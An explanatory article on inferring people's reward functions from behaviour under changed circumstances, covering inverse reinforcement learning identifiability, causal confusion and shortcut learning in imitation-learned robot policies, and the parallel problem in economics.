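# Inferring what people wanted from behaviour under circumstances that no longer hold

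## What does it mean to separate what people wanted from what their situation forced?

Behaviour depends on what people want and on their circumstances: the tools, options and money they have, the rules they live under and the facts they know. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, trace the problem of inferring wants from behaviour to Kalman, who asked in 1964 whether someone watching an optimal controller could recover the cost function it minimises. Economists took up the question in the 1970s, and computer scientists in the late 1990s. When circumstances change, anyone who must choose on behalf of the same people, or predict what they will do, has to know which part of their old behaviour came from their wants and which part from their old situation.

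Take a household of 1850 that salts its meat. Salt keeps meat from spoiling, and some people like the taste; either motive would explain the habit. Let *u* be the value the household puts on having edible meat, and *t* the value it puts on a salty taste. Suppose that salted meat stays edible with probability 0.9 and unsalted meat with probability 0.1. The expected value of salting is then 0.9*u* + *t*, and the expected value of leaving the meat plain is 0.1*u*. (Strictly, nobody tastes meat that has spoilt. Counting the taste only for edible meat would turn *t* into 0.9*t* and alter nothing of substance.)

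People do not pick the better option every time, so the observer also needs a behavioural model, an assumption about how wants produce choices. A common one makes the probability of each option proportional to the exponential of its value. With two options, the log-odds of salting (the logarithm of the probability of salting divided by the probability of not salting) then equal the difference in expected value:

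log-odds of salting = (0.9*u* + *t*) − 0.1*u* = 0.8*u* + *t*

Cao and colleagues derive this rule for an agent who maximises reward plus a bonus for randomness. Without the bonus, the agent would always take the best option, and its choices come closer to a coin toss as the bonus grows. The kitchen example sets the size of the bonus to 1, which fixes the units of *u* and *t*.

A household that cares only about keeping its meat from spoiling might have *u* = 5 and *t* = 0. Its log-odds are 4, so it salts 98% of the time. A household that cares only about the taste, with *u* = 0 and *t* = 4, has the same log-odds and salts just as often. Suppose both households then get a refrigerator that keeps salted and unsalted meat equally well. The terms in *u* cancel, and the log-odds are *t*. The first household no longer has a reason to prefer either option and salts 50% of the time, while the second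 still salts 98% of the time.

Nor are these the only two candidates. Every pair for which 0.8*u* + *t* = 4 fits the old behaviour perfectly:

| Values | Salts in 1850 | Salts with a refrigerator |
|---|---|---|
| *u* = 0, *t* = 4 | 98% | 98% |
| *u* = 2.5, *t* = 2 | 98% | 88% |
| *u* = 5, *t* = 0 | 98% | 50% |
| *u* = 10, *t* = −4 | 98% | 2% |

The household in the last row dislikes salt and puts up with it for the sake of the meat. Watching any of the four households for a century would make the estimate of 98% very exact, but it would not help an observer separate *u* from *t*. The same ambiguity would arise with other numbers. A hard frost would help more than the century of watching, because plain meat would then keep as well as salted meat, and the households would begin to behave differently. In this example, separating wants from circumstances means finding *u* and *t* individually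 instead of only their weighted sum.

### The parts of the problem

Researchers usually write such a problem as a Markov decision process, a standard model of choice over time. A *state* is the situation at one moment, here fresh meat on the table, edible meat in the larder, or spoilt meat. An *action* is something the household can do in a state, such as salting the meat or leaving it plain. The *transition dynamics* are the probabilities that each action in each state leads to each next state, here the 0.9 and the 0.1. The *reward function* gives a value to each state and action, so it includes *u* and *t*. A *policy* is a rule giving the probability of each action in each state, such as "salt fresh meat 98% of the time". The household is the *demonstrator*, and a record of what it did is a *demonstration*. The refrigerator changes the transition dynamics but not the reward function. The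 policy depends on both, so it changes too.

The boundary between the reward function and the circumstances depends partly on how the observer writes the problem down. In *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch*, Viano, Huang and colleagues (2020) attach reward only to states, because the worth of an action depends on the transition dynamics and a learner should not carry a reward for the action itself into a new environment. This keeps the observer from mistakenly concluding that the household loved salting for its own sake. But it does not solve the problem in the example, because "edible and salty" is also a state, and placing a value on it has the same effect as *t*.

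Patience is another borderline case. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hao, van der Laan and colleagues, 2026) studies how to carry a reward from one environment to another, say from a closed test track to city streets. It allows the transition dynamics, the degree of randomness in choice and the discount factor to differ between the two. The discount factor sets how much less a later reward counts than an immediate one, so letting it differ treats patience as a circumstance. Sometimes that is right, as when a household discounts next month's meat because thieves raid the larder. But a household that is merely impatient discounts it too, and that looks more like a want.

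### Copying the behaviour or inferring the reward

One way to learn from the household is behavioural cloning, which means learning to predict and reproduce the demonstrator's actions without modelling what they were for. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, describes the learner as adjusting its policy until the recorded actions are as probable as possible. The household salted 98 joints out of 100, so the copy salts 98% of the time, and goes on doing so after the refrigerator arrives. That suits the household that likes salt and does no harm to the indifferent one (*t* = 0), but it is nearly the reverse of what the household that dislikes salt would now choose. Goel, Pei and Wang (2026) point out in *Learning When to Stop* that cloning has strong guarantees while the transition dynamics stay the same, but that those guarantees become empty when the dynamics shift.

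Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) tries to infer the reward function instead. Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* defined it as the problem of "extracting a reward function given observed, optimal behavior". The learner takes the transition dynamics and a behavioural model as given, and looks for a reward function under which the recorded behaviour would have been likely. It can then use that function to work out what to do in a new kitchen. Ng and Russell argued that the reward function is "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task", a line quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*.

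The economist Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that people's decision rules change whenever the conditions relevant to their decisions change, so a model fitted to old decisions will mislead a government that is about to alter those conditions. Cao and colleagues conclude from this that, for many purposes, an observer needs the specific reward function people were acting on, rather than just any reward function that reproduces their behaviour.

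The salted meat example shows why that requirement matters. IRL applied to the records of 1850 returns a pair for which 0.8*u* + *t* = 4, but which one depends on how the algorithm breaks ties. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) provides a way to measure the harm from a wrong pair. The learner acts in the new environment on the reward it inferred, and the measure is how much value the demonstrator loses, judged by the demonstrator's own reward function. The paper's measure includes the bonus for randomness, which the following figures leave out.

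Suppose the household likes salt (*t* = 4) and the learner has inferred *u* = 5, *t* = 0. With the refrigerator running, the learner salts half the meat, and the household gains an average of 2 from the taste, where its own choices would have gained it 3.9. Suppose instead that the household dislikes salt (*t* = −4) and the learner has inferred *t* = 4. The learner salts 98% of the meat, as a copy would have done, and the household loses an average of 3.9, where its own choices would have lost it 0.1. In the kitchen of 1850 both errors did no harm, so nobody there could have noticed them. Villin and colleagues describe the advantage of IRL as being that a reward can "in principle" transfer to new dynamics where a cloned policy cannot, but they note that demonstrations from one environment leave the reward ambiguous.

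### How circumstances can differ

A refrigerator changes the consequences of actions. Technical work on IRL has treated this kind of change most fully, but Viano and colleagues observed that almost all algorithms assumed that the demonstrator and learner shared a single environment. Their example is an autonomous car that learns from demonstrations in another car with different technical characteristics. They model the two cars as decision processes that differ only in their transition dynamics, so the same action can have different consequences in each. In principle, the fix is simply to put the new probabilities into the equation, but this requires knowing *u* and *t* separately.

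New options break a different assumption, that the available actions stay the same. Suppose the household gets a freezer instead, which keeps meat as well as salt does but adds no taste, so freezing is worth 0.9*u*. Under the same behavioural model, the household with *u* = 5 and *t* = 0 splits almost evenly between salting and freezing and leaves meat plain about 1% of the time, while the household with *u* = 0 and *t* = 4 still salts 96% of the time. Behavioural cloning cannot predict how often either household will freeze meat, because freezing never occurs in the record. A reward function can cover freezing if the observer defined it over outcomes such as edible meat rather than over the old actions. Hao and colleagues, like Viano and colleagues, keep the states and actions the same in both environments, so their results do not apply to this case.

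People's choices also depend on what they can afford. The review *Sodium Chloride in Food* describes how salt went from a luxury to a cheap, common product over the centuries. Let *c* be the value of whatever else the household could have bought with the money. The log-odds become 0.8*u* + *t* − *c*, and with *c* = 6 a household for which 0.8*u* + *t* = 4 salts only 12% of the time. An observer who leaves out *c* will conclude that the household hardly cares for salted meat, when it actually needs the money for bread. Since *c* depends on income as well as price, two households with the same tastes and facing the same prices can behave differently. The observer's mistake is to assume that how often people choose something measures how much they want it.

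Rules can mislead in the same direction. Salt cod became a staple in Catholic countries on Fridays and during Lent, when the church forbade meat. Someone who saw only the Friday dinners would conclude that these people loved cod very much, wrongly assuming that the diners had every option the observer considered. The rule stopped them from eating beef without changing how much they wanted it. But a devout family may also *want* to keep the fast, and then their obedience reflects their wants as well as their circumstances.

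The household acted on its beliefs about the meat, which may have differed from the true probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. If it believed that salting raised the chance of edible meat only from 0.1 to 0.5, its log-odds were 0.4*u* + *t*, and a household indifferent to the taste must have had *u* = 10, not 5, to salt as often as it did. Facts that nobody knew are even harder to allow for. *Advances in Reducing Salt Content in Processed Meats with Basic Amino Acids* cites an estimate that high salt consumption caused about 3 million deaths in 2017. Let *h* be the value the household puts on avoiding such harm, and *q* the probability it assigned to that harm when deciding whether to salt. The log-odds are then 0.8*u* + *t* − *qh*. If households in 1850 had never heard of the danger, *q* was zero, so those with the same *u* and *t* would have salted equally often, however much they valued avoiding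 the harm. An observer who assumes their beliefs matched the facts would misread their choices. Correcting *q* for a modern household is easy, but the result depends on *h*, about which the old record contains no information.

In all of these changes, *u* and *t* have stayed the same. Hao and colleagues assume this when they give both environments one reward function, and so do Villin and colleagues. The actual history of salt casts doubt on this assumption. According to the Institute of Medicine's *Strategies to Reduce Sodium Intake in the United States* (2010), people historically added salt to food mainly to preserve it, and refrigeration reduced the need, yet sodium levels remain high, especially in processed foods. The Institute also cites a historian's estimate that people in France and Britain in 1850 consumed 4,000 to 5,000 milligrams of sodium a day from food. If the estimate is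 reliable, their intake was within the range of many societies today.

People went on salting after the refrigerator came, but we can't infer *u* = 0, *t* = 4 in the kitchen equation from that alone. The estimate covers all food, not just meat, and manufacturers, for whom salt is a cheap way to make food palatable, now do much of the salting. People's liking for salt also changes with their diet. *Behavioural Nudges, Physico-Chemical Solutions, and Sensory Strategies to Reduce People’s Salt Consumption* describes an experiment in which Gary Beauchamp and colleagues put people on a controlled low-sodium diet. Within one to two months, the amount of salt they liked best in soup or crackers fell by 40 or 50 percent. *The Influence of Taste Liking* reports that liking also rises when people eat more salt, but leaves open whether small changes in diet have any such effect.

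So the assumption that one fixed reward function explains both the old and the new behaviour may be false. A household could have started with *u* = 5 and *t* = 0, salted its meat for years only to preserve it, and gradually come to like the taste, so that *t* rose to 4. This change would be hard to see in the record, because the rate of salting would rise only from 98% to just under 100%. After getting a refrigerator, the household would still salt its meat 98% of the time, because of a taste it did not have when it began.

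## Why does copying old behaviour fail when circumstances change?

A system that copies a household that salted its meat in 1850 works well until the refrigerator arrives, when it keeps salting meat that could be chilled instead. Many such systems fail sooner, because letting the system act already changes the circumstances. The demonstrator's actions led to the situations in the record, but the system's own actions lead to the situations it will face, so a pattern that held in the record may no longer hold.

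### The brake light

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates the problem with two networks that learn to drive by behavioural cloning. One sees pictures of the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on as soon as the driver brakes. The other sees the same pictures with the dashboard masked. Both predict the driver's recorded actions well, but only the network without the dashboard drives well on the road. The network that sees the dashboard has learned to brake when the brake light is on. It treats the light, which only accompanied the driver's braking, as the cause, an error called causal confusion.

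Such a rule can pass a test on recordings and still fail when it controls the car. Suppose the record has 1,000 frames and ten stops of 20 frames each, and the light in each frame shows whether the driver was braking one frame earlier. The rule "brake if the light is on" gets two frames wrong per stop: the first frame of braking, when the light is still off, and the first frame after braking ends, when it is still on. The rule matches the driver in 980 of the 1,000 frames, and it would do about as well on new recordings of the same driver. But when the rule controls the car, the light is off at the start, so the car does not brake, the light stays off, and the car never stops.

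De Haan and colleagues reproduced the effect in five standard tasks: MountainCar (driving an underpowered car up a hill), Hopper (controlling a one-legged robot) and the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. One set of networks also received the demonstrator's previous action, either as a number added to the state or as a symbol drawn on the screen. The comparison networks had the same design and demonstrations, but received random noise instead of the number, or a screen without the symbol. Both sets predicted held-out actions almost perfectly, yet the networks with the extra information needed many more demonstrations to perform the tasks as well as the comparison networks, or never did. In Pong, they played worse even though they predicted the demonstrator's actions better.

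The same paper reprints results from Dequan Wang and colleagues, who trained driving policies in the video game Grand Theft Auto V with and without the car's past positions as input. The policy with past positions predicted held-out driving better (perplexity of 0.83 against 0.99, where lower is better), but it drove only about half as far, with an average of 2.9 interventions instead of 1.3.

A state with *n* separate features allows 2ⁿ possible sets of causes. To find the true causes, de Haan and colleagues trained a single network to act on any of these sets by switching features off at random during training. They then tried two ways of choosing among the sets. One was to let the network act on different sets and see which runs scored well. The other was to ask the demonstrator what to do in the situations where the candidate policies disagreed most.

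In MountainCar and Hopper, both methods identified the true causes and dropped the previous action. Acting took tens of runs. Asking took far fewer questions than DAgger, a standard method in which the demonstrator labels situations the learner has reached. DAgger needed hundreds of labels in MountainCar and tens of thousands in Hopper. In Pong and UpNDown, acting restored performance to the level of networks that had never seen the extra symbol, but asking did not help in the Atari games.

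The record alone would not have shown which features caused the demonstrator's actions. In MountainCar, the previous state and action fully determine the present state. Once a statistical test accounts for them, no feature of the present state adds much information about what the demonstrator will do, whether or not that feature is a cause. De Haan and colleagues measured less than 0.03 bits of additional information for both the true causes and the false one. Both of their remedies therefore need information from outside the record. Scoring the runs requires a measure of what the demonstrator wanted, and asking questions requires a demonstrator who can still answer. An observer studying the household of 1850 has no such measure and cannot question its members.

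### Causal confusion or covariate shift?

In *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) agree that these failures occur but reject confounding as the explanation. The confounders that cause problems for causal inference are common causes that the analyst cannot observe. Spencer and colleagues found none in these experiments, because the learner could observe all the variables. If they are right, the recorded link between situation and action is the one a controlled experiment would reveal, and a flexible enough network with unlimited data from every situation would recover the demonstrator's policy.

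On their account, the problem is covariate shift, meaning the learner meets inputs that differ from those it trained on. Feedback makes the shift worse. If a car brakes by mistake, its next input shows that it was just braking, which leads it to brake again, and it gets stuck. If the learner errs with probability *ε* at each step in the demonstrator's situations, its chance of making a mistake over *T* steps is about *Tε*. That mistake may lead it into unfamiliar situations where it errs for up to *T* further steps, so the expected number of errors can grow as *T*²*ε*. With *ε* = 0.001 and *T* = 100, that is about 10 errors, compared with 0.1 if one mistake didn't lead to others.

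The invented driving record gives some support to this view. The brake-light rule gets 20 frames wrong, while the rule "brake for pedestrians" gets none wrong, so the record contains evidence against the brake-light rule. A network may miss this evidence because a lamp is easier to detect than a pedestrian and there are only 20 such frames. That would be a shortage of data or modelling power, and more of both should fix the problem.

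A researcher could test this by training a flexible model on more and more demonstrations that cover every situation the learner will get into. If the failure disappears, Spencer and colleagues are right about that case. If it persists, the demonstrator was responding to something missing from the learner's input, and Spencer and colleagues agree that cloning would then fail even with infinite data. They report that cloning came close to the demonstrator on most of seven standard control tasks, such as Hopper, where it scored 3,258 against 3,554. They also say they got reasonable results where de Haan's were weak, after repeating the experiments with stronger optimisation and different models. But the scores in their comparison are for the ordinary tasks, without the previous action as an added input, so they do not settle the disputed case.

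De Haan and colleagues agree with Spencer and colleagues that a false cue does harm only when the distribution of situations shifts. Their practical disagreement is over how to fix the problem. Spencer and colleagues propose to run the learner in a simulator, see which situations it gets into, and give more weight to the demonstrator's actions in those situations. This works only if the demonstrator visited them at least occasionally. Otherwise, they say, the learner has to go back and ask the demonstrator. For example, records from 1850 contain no kitchens with refrigerators, so reweighting them can't show what people would do in one.

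### When more data would help

The brake light is a misleading cue that the learner can see. At some point in every stop, either the light or the true cause of braking is present without the other, so each new demonstration adds a little evidence about which one matters.

Sometimes the demonstrator acts on a cause that only the demonstrator can see. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska, 2025) gives the example of a learner that copies an airline's ticket pricing. The airline's experts know about seasons and events that the dataset omits. The final prices also depend on operating costs, which are missing from the dataset and which the experts did not know when they set their profit margins. These two omissions affect the learner differently. Without data on seasons and events, the learner can at best use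 recent history to guess what the experts knew.

Changes in cost can lead a clone to learn a false rule. Suppose costs rise for two weeks. Experts raise the price in the first week, sales fall, and the price is still high in the second week. The clone may learn that experts raise prices when sales are low, although no expert did so. More records of the same kind would make this estimate more precise without correcting it.

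Shao and colleagues point out that without further assumptions it is generally impossible to identify the experts' policy from such data. They assume that hidden costs add to the price and that costs far enough apart in time are independent. Events from before the current cost shock can then help predict today's situation but are unrelated to the shock. The learner looks for a policy whose prices match the recorded ones on average, given only this older history, which economists call an instrument. Averaging this way cancels out the shocks. In a simulated ticket market with 40 recorded runs of 500 steps, ordinary cloning earned little more than a random policy, while this method came closest to the experts. Its advantage shrank as the shocks lasted longer, because older history predicts the present less well. The method also requires an assumption about how long a shock lasts, which Shao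 and colleagues concede the data generally cannot verify.

Some circumstances never varied in the records at all. Suppose that no household in the records of 1850 had a refrigerator or lived through a hard frost. The rules "salt the meat" and "salt the meat if it would otherwise spoil" then make the same prediction for every household on record. For each new record, an observer should multiply the odds between the two rules by the ratio of the probabilities they give to that record. This ratio is always 1, so even a million records leave the odds where they started. A better network would not change the odds either, since both rules already fit perfectly. This is worse than the brake light example, where 20 frames in 1,000 favoured the right rule.

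In *PerturBot*, Liu, Sima and colleagues (2026) use information theory to make the same point about robot arms. In successful demonstrations, the arm always lifts after the gripper closes on an object. The decision to lift therefore has zero entropy, meaning there is no uncertainty for the camera images to reduce. As a result, nothing in the demonstrations teaches the robot to check whether the gripper is holding anything. Their baseline robot lifted in 82% of the trials in which the gripper had closed on nothing.

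A record in which the decision never varies poses a different problem from one in which the decision varies but a cue always varies with it. For example, a camera on a robot's wrist shows the target object in close-up because the operator is reaching for it, so the robot may learn to grab whatever is near the camera. Engineers who know this can add a decoy to the old pictures, and the recorded movement will still be correct. But editing the pictures can't show what the operator would have done after an empty grasp. Someone has to record that. Similarly, to learn what people who own refrigerators do, someone has to watch them or ask them, or else make an assumption about them.

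### Rewards can be confused too

Inferring a reward function instead of copying actions does not remove the danger. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, studied rewards learned from comparisons, in which someone judges which of two runs is better. They modelled these judgements as in the salting example, using each run's total reward. For each of three simulated tasks, they generated 52,326 comparisons from a known reward function, learned a reward from them, and trained a policy to maximise the learned reward.

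The learned rewards predicted between 93% and 98% of new comparisons correctly, but the policies trained on them performed badly. A robot arm that had to reach a target succeeded in 10% of runs, compared with 83% for a policy trained on the true reward. One that had to scratch an itch succeeded in 1%, compared with 97%. The learned reward gave the bad policies higher scores than the good ones, so the optimiser did not cause the failure.

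A third robot had to feed a person. Nearly all the runs in its data brought the spoon towards the mouth from the front, so the spoon usually got nearer to the mouth as it moved further back. The learned reward favoured moving further back, and the robot moved the spoon towards the back of the person's head. Training a policy to maximise a reward will lead it to situations where a false cue no longer matches the true goal, if the false cue gives a higher reward there. Tien and colleagues found that leaving irrelevant inputs out of the reaching task greatly improved performance, but they knew which inputs were irrelevant because they had the true reward function. Even when every input is relevant, the ambiguity of rewards inferred from behaviour remains a problem.

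### General-purpose robots

Recent robot policies are large networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements, and they train on demonstrations from many laboratories. *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (Xing, Luo and colleagues, 2025) examined three policies trained on Open X-Embodiment, a collection of more than a million recorded episodes. When told to put a spoon on a towel in a simulated scene, all three went to pick up a Coke can. The spoon and Coke tasks came from different parts of the collection, and the policies responded to how the scene looked instead of to the instruction. Relying on an easy but irrelevant cue in this way is called shortcut learning.

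Xing and colleagues explain why such a large collection can fail in this way. Each laboratory films a few tasks from a few viewpoints, and the laboratories hardly overlap. For two equally large datasets with no overlap, they show that the dependence between task and viewpoint, on a scale from 0 to 1, is 4/(*C* + 4), where *C* is the variety of tasks plus the variety of viewpoints within each dataset, in bits, summed over both datasets. If each dataset contains one task filmed from one viewpoint, *C* is 0 and the dependence is 1, so the viewpoint identifies the task. The dependence falls to 1/3 when each dataset contains every combination of four tasks and four viewpoints equally often, which makes *C* 8.

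They tested this on a real robot arm with π0, a general-purpose policy from the company Physical Intelligence. After further training on two instructions, each filmed from a different viewpoint, the policy succeeded in only 20% of trials when they swapped the viewpoints. Adding demonstrations with a third object, filmed from both viewpoints, raised this to 75%. When they instead generated artificial pictures of the old demonstrations from the opposite viewpoint, success rose to 55%. But more variety did not always help. When they increased the number of viewpoints in a simulation from two to ten but gave each task its own, success on new combinations fell to zero.

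Liu and colleagues directly compared training on more data with training on different data. They trained π0.5, a successor to π0, to put a named object into a named container. Their method inserts decoys into the wrist camera's images and makes the instructions more detailed. It also adds random movements and failed attempts, labelled with what the robot actually did.

| Training | Task success | Goes for a distractor | Lifts after an empty grasp |
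|---|---|---|---|
| Original demonstrations | 42% | 68% | 82% |
| Twice as many demonstrations | 48% | 66% | 80% |
| Wrist camera removed | 26% | 12% | 88% |
| All three changes to the data | 84% | 20% | 24% |

Doubling the demonstrations raised the success rate by six percentage points, but each figure comes from 50 trials, so that gain could easily be chance. The gain from changing the demonstrations is unlikely to be chance. Adding only the random and failed movements cut the rate of lifting after an empty grasp from 82% to 44%, as expected if the original demonstrations lacked variation at that point.

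The row for the missing camera shows the drawback of hiding an input, because the robot is hardly ever distracted but often cannot find the right object. Hiding an input works better when the learner doesn't need it. In *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation*, Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026) leave a large policy unchanged and train a small module to add corrections, using the difference between what a human operator did and the action the large policy proposed. If the module receives the proposed action as an input, it can cancel that action and try to produce the operator's whole behaviour by itself, which is far too hard for it. They prove that this is an exact solution to the learning problem, so more data cannot remove it. On a simulated task of sticking down a thermal pad, the large policy alone succeeded in 57.5% of trials. The success rate was 40% with a module that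 received the proposed action and 95% with one that received only the action's size.

The data explain only part of this failure. In *When Listening Becomes Easier*, Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026) trained different models on the same two simulated tasks, each with its own viewpoint. After they swapped the viewpoints, π0 attempted the task that belonged to the viewpoint, rather than the one it was told to do, in 99% of trials. SmolVLA, a much smaller model, never did this, but it completed the task it was told to do in only 10% of trials. Following the viewpoint and following the instruction fitted the training data equally well, so the models' design and earlier training must have determined which rule each one learned.

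Gerigk and colleagues then changed the training to make the policy follow the instruction instead of the viewpoint. They added a classifier that predicts the task from the processed pictures, and trained the visual part of the network to make that prediction harder. This made the pictures an unstable guide to the task, so the policy came to rely on the instruction. For π0, success with swapped viewpoints rose from 0% to 48%, with no real loss on the original pairings. For π0.5, average success with swapped viewpoints rose from 0% to 28%, but one of the three training runs still followed the viewpoint about 90% of the time, and success on the original pairings fell from 66% to 45%. The method also requires choosing how strongly to train against the classifier. Gerigk and colleagues chose this setting by testing the policy with the cues swapped, and there is still no reliable way to choose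 it from the original circumstances alone.

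## Why can't behaviour under one set of circumstances show what people wanted?

Cao and colleagues prove that an observer cannot determine the reward function from behaviour under one set of circumstances. This holds even if the record is endless and contains no misleading cues, and the observer knows exactly how each action led to each next state and how wants produced choices.

### One free number for each state

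The proof depends on a quantity that the observer cannot see. The value function *v* gives, for each state *s*, the total that the demonstrator can expect from that state onwards, counting later rewards for less and including the bonus for randomness. An action *a* is worth its immediate reward plus the discounted value of wherever it leads:

worth of *a* in *s* = r(s,a) + γ Σ T(s′|s,a) v(s′)

Here γ is the discount factor, T(s′|s,a) is the probability that the action leads to the next state s′, and the sum runs over all next states. Let λ be the size of the bonus for randomness. Under the behavioural model, the logarithm of the probability of choosing an action, log π(a|s), equals the worth of the action minus v(s), all divided by λ. Rearranging gives the reward:

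r(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) − γ Σ T(s′|s,a) v(s′) + v(s)

The first term comes directly from the recorded behaviour and is higher for actions the demonstrator chose more often. The second subtracts the future value the action leads to, because an action chosen for its consequences needs less immediate reward to explain it. The third is the same for every action in a state, so it does not affect the choice there, but it makes the rewards from that state onwards add up to v(s).

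The observer knows everything on the right-hand side except *v*. Cao and colleagues prove that every *v*, not just the true one, gives a consistent answer. The observer can choose any number for each state and compute the rewards from the formula. A demonstrator with those rewards would behave exactly as recorded, and its value function would be the numbers the observer chose.

If the demonstrator's value function were higher than the chosen numbers anywhere, the excess would be largest in some state. The immediate rewards were constructed to fit the chosen numbers, so that excess would have to come from later states, where it is no larger and is discounted by γ. The largest excess would therefore be at most γ times itself, which is impossible for a positive number when γ is below 1. The same argument rules out a shortfall.

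Counting the unknowns gives the same result. With *n* states and *k* actions, there are *nk* unknown rewards. The probabilities in each state add up to 1, so the record supplies only *n*(*k* − 1) independent numbers, which is *n* too few. One of the missing numbers never affects a choice, because raising *v* equally in every state adds the same amount to every reward, but the other *n* − 1 can matter a great deal.

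A demonstrator who always takes the best action reveals even less about what they wanted. A reward function that gives the same reward everywhere makes every action optimal, so it is consistent with anything such a demonstrator does.

### A household and its cow

Suppose a household has either one cow or none. Without a cow, it can rear a calf and have a cow the next year, or go without. With a cow, it can keep the animal for another year or slaughter it. An observer sees it make each choice half the time. Let λ = 1 and γ = 0.9, and let *v* be 0 when the household has no cow. The observer can then pick any value of *v* for having one. The table gives the rewards for three of these values, leaving out the log 0.5 that appears in every reward.

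| Action | v(cow) = 0 | v(cow) = 10 | v(cow) = −10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go without | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Rear a calf | 0 | −9 | 9 |
| Keep the cow | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Slaughter the cow | 0 | 10 | −10 |

The three households behave identically but want different things. The first doesn't care about rearing calves, milk, beef or slaughtering cows. The second finds rearing a calf a great deal of trouble, likes milk a little and likes beef a lot. Rearing a calf takes 9 units of trouble now and brings a cow that the household will value at 10 next year, which is equivalent to 9 today, so it is indifferent between rearing the calf and not rearing it. The third enjoys rearing calves and hates slaughtering cows.

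Giving every state the same value picks out the first household. Cao and colleagues point out that many IRL methods do this implicitly, because they treat the demonstrator as considering only the immediate reward.

Now suppose a cattle disease kills half of calves and cows before the next year. For the beef-eating household, rearing is now worth −9 + 0.9 × 0.5 × 10 = −4.5 compared with going without, so it rears a calf only 1% of the time. The indifferent household still does so 50% of the time. The household that hates slaughter does so 99% of the time, because the disease will often kill the animal before the household has to. An observer with a perfect record of the years before the disease could not have predicted which of these three rates a household would show.

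### Why the error stays hidden

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that, under two standard models of noisy choice, all the reward functions that fit the recorded behaviour rank every possible policy in the same order, as long as the transition dynamics and the discount factor stay the same. A learner that acts on any of them under those conditions will therefore do as well as if it had the true reward function.

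The ranking stays the same because the differences cancel over time. Potential shaping, which Andrew Ng and colleagues described in 1999, assigns a number Φ to each state and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from *s* to s′. It subtracts on leaving a state what it added on arrival, so over a whole lifetime only the number for the starting state is left, and no choice can change that. The beef-eating household gives up 9 when it rears a calf and gets the equivalent back later, however long it keeps the cow.

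Ng and colleagues proved that potential shaping leaves the best policies unchanged under *any* transition dynamics. The three households still behaved differently under the disease because their rewards depend on their actions, whereas potential shaping attaches rewards to where the household ends up. If the second household's rewards were a shaped version of the first's, it would mind the trouble of rearing only when the calf lived, and it would enjoy the beef even from a cow that died of disease. It would then go on rearing calves half the time. Before the disease every calf lived, so a penalty of 9 for rearing was equivalent to a penalty of 9 for rearing a calf that lived.

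### Moving reward between outcomes

Skalse and Abate describe this second kind of freedom in general terms, using reward functions that can depend on the state, the action and the next state. If an action leads to two outcomes with equal probability, an observer can raise the reward for one by any amount and lower the reward for the other by the same amount without changing the average, so the behaviour stays the same. Outcomes that never occurred can have any reward. The households that salted meat for its taste differed in much the same way from those that salted it to preserve it, since the first group valued the action and the second valued its likely result.

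Their main example is a grid on which an agent can try to move up, down, left or right. In the old environment the ground is slippery, so an agent that tries to go right moves straight right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right, each with probability 1/3. The other directions work the same way. One reward function gives 1 for any move that ends further right and −1 for any that ends further left. Another gives −1 for straight right and 2 for either diagonal to the right, with the signs reversed on the left. Both give 0 for straight up or down. Trying to go right earns an average of 1 under both functions, since (−1 + 2 + 2)/3 = 1. Trying to go left earns an average of −1 under both, and trying to go up or down averages 0, so no behaviour on the slippery grid can show which function the agent has. If the ground dries and every move goes straight, the first function rewards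 going right and the second rewards going left.

Skalse and Abate prove that this can happen whenever the transition dynamics change. For any policy the observer recorded, some of the reward functions that fit it are as far apart in the new environment as the paper's distance measure allows, like the two on the dry grid. This holds even if the change is tiny or affects only one state, because there is no limit to how much reward an observer can move. In the cow example, a disease that killed only 1% of cattle would still reduce rearing to 1% if v(cow) were 500 instead of 10.

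A change in patience causes a similar problem. If the beef-eating household's discount factor falls from 0.9 to 0.8, next year's cow is worth only 8 today, and the household rears a calf 27% of the time. The indifferent household's behaviour does not change. Skalse and Abate prove that preferences inferred under one discount factor are also not guaranteed to carry over to another, unless actions have no effect on what happens next.

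These results describe the worst case. Some reward functions that fit the record will transfer well, and a learner might happen to choose one. Skalse and Abate note that if the true reward is probably simple, and the learner is biased towards simple rewards, the reward it chooses may well be close to the true one. But the record does not show that people's wants are simple. In the cow example, a bias towards simplicity would favour the reward function of a household that doesn't care about cows, even if the family likes beef.

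### The same problem in economics

Economists met this problem when advising governments. In the 1960s and early 1970s, many of them used statistical models of past data, which implied that a country could have permanently lower unemployment if it accepted higher inflation. Lucas criticised these models in 1976. If a government tried to exploit the pattern, people would come to expect the inflation and decide differently, and the pattern would change. In the terms used here, economists had cloned the policy people followed under past circumstances and treated it as permanent.

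One response was to estimate what people were trying to achieve and work out their new decisions from that. Dynamic discrete choice models do this for someone who repeatedly picks one of a few options with an eye to the future. In place of a bonus for randomness, they assume that each option's payoff includes a random shock that the researcher cannot see. With one common assumption about the shocks, this gives the same formula for the choice probabilities. (The assumption is mostly a matter of convenience, and Christensen and Connault (2019), in *Counterfactual Sensitivity and Robustness*, warn that predictions can be very sensitive to it.)

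Dynamic discrete choice models have the same shortfall. With *A* actions and *X* states, there are *AX* payoffs but only (*A* − 1)*X* independent choice probabilities, so a researcher must add *X* restrictions from another source. Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues (2021), in *Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models*, credit this result to John Rust (1994) and to Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar (2002). Cao and colleagues reached the same count for IRL almost two decades after Magnac and Thesmar.

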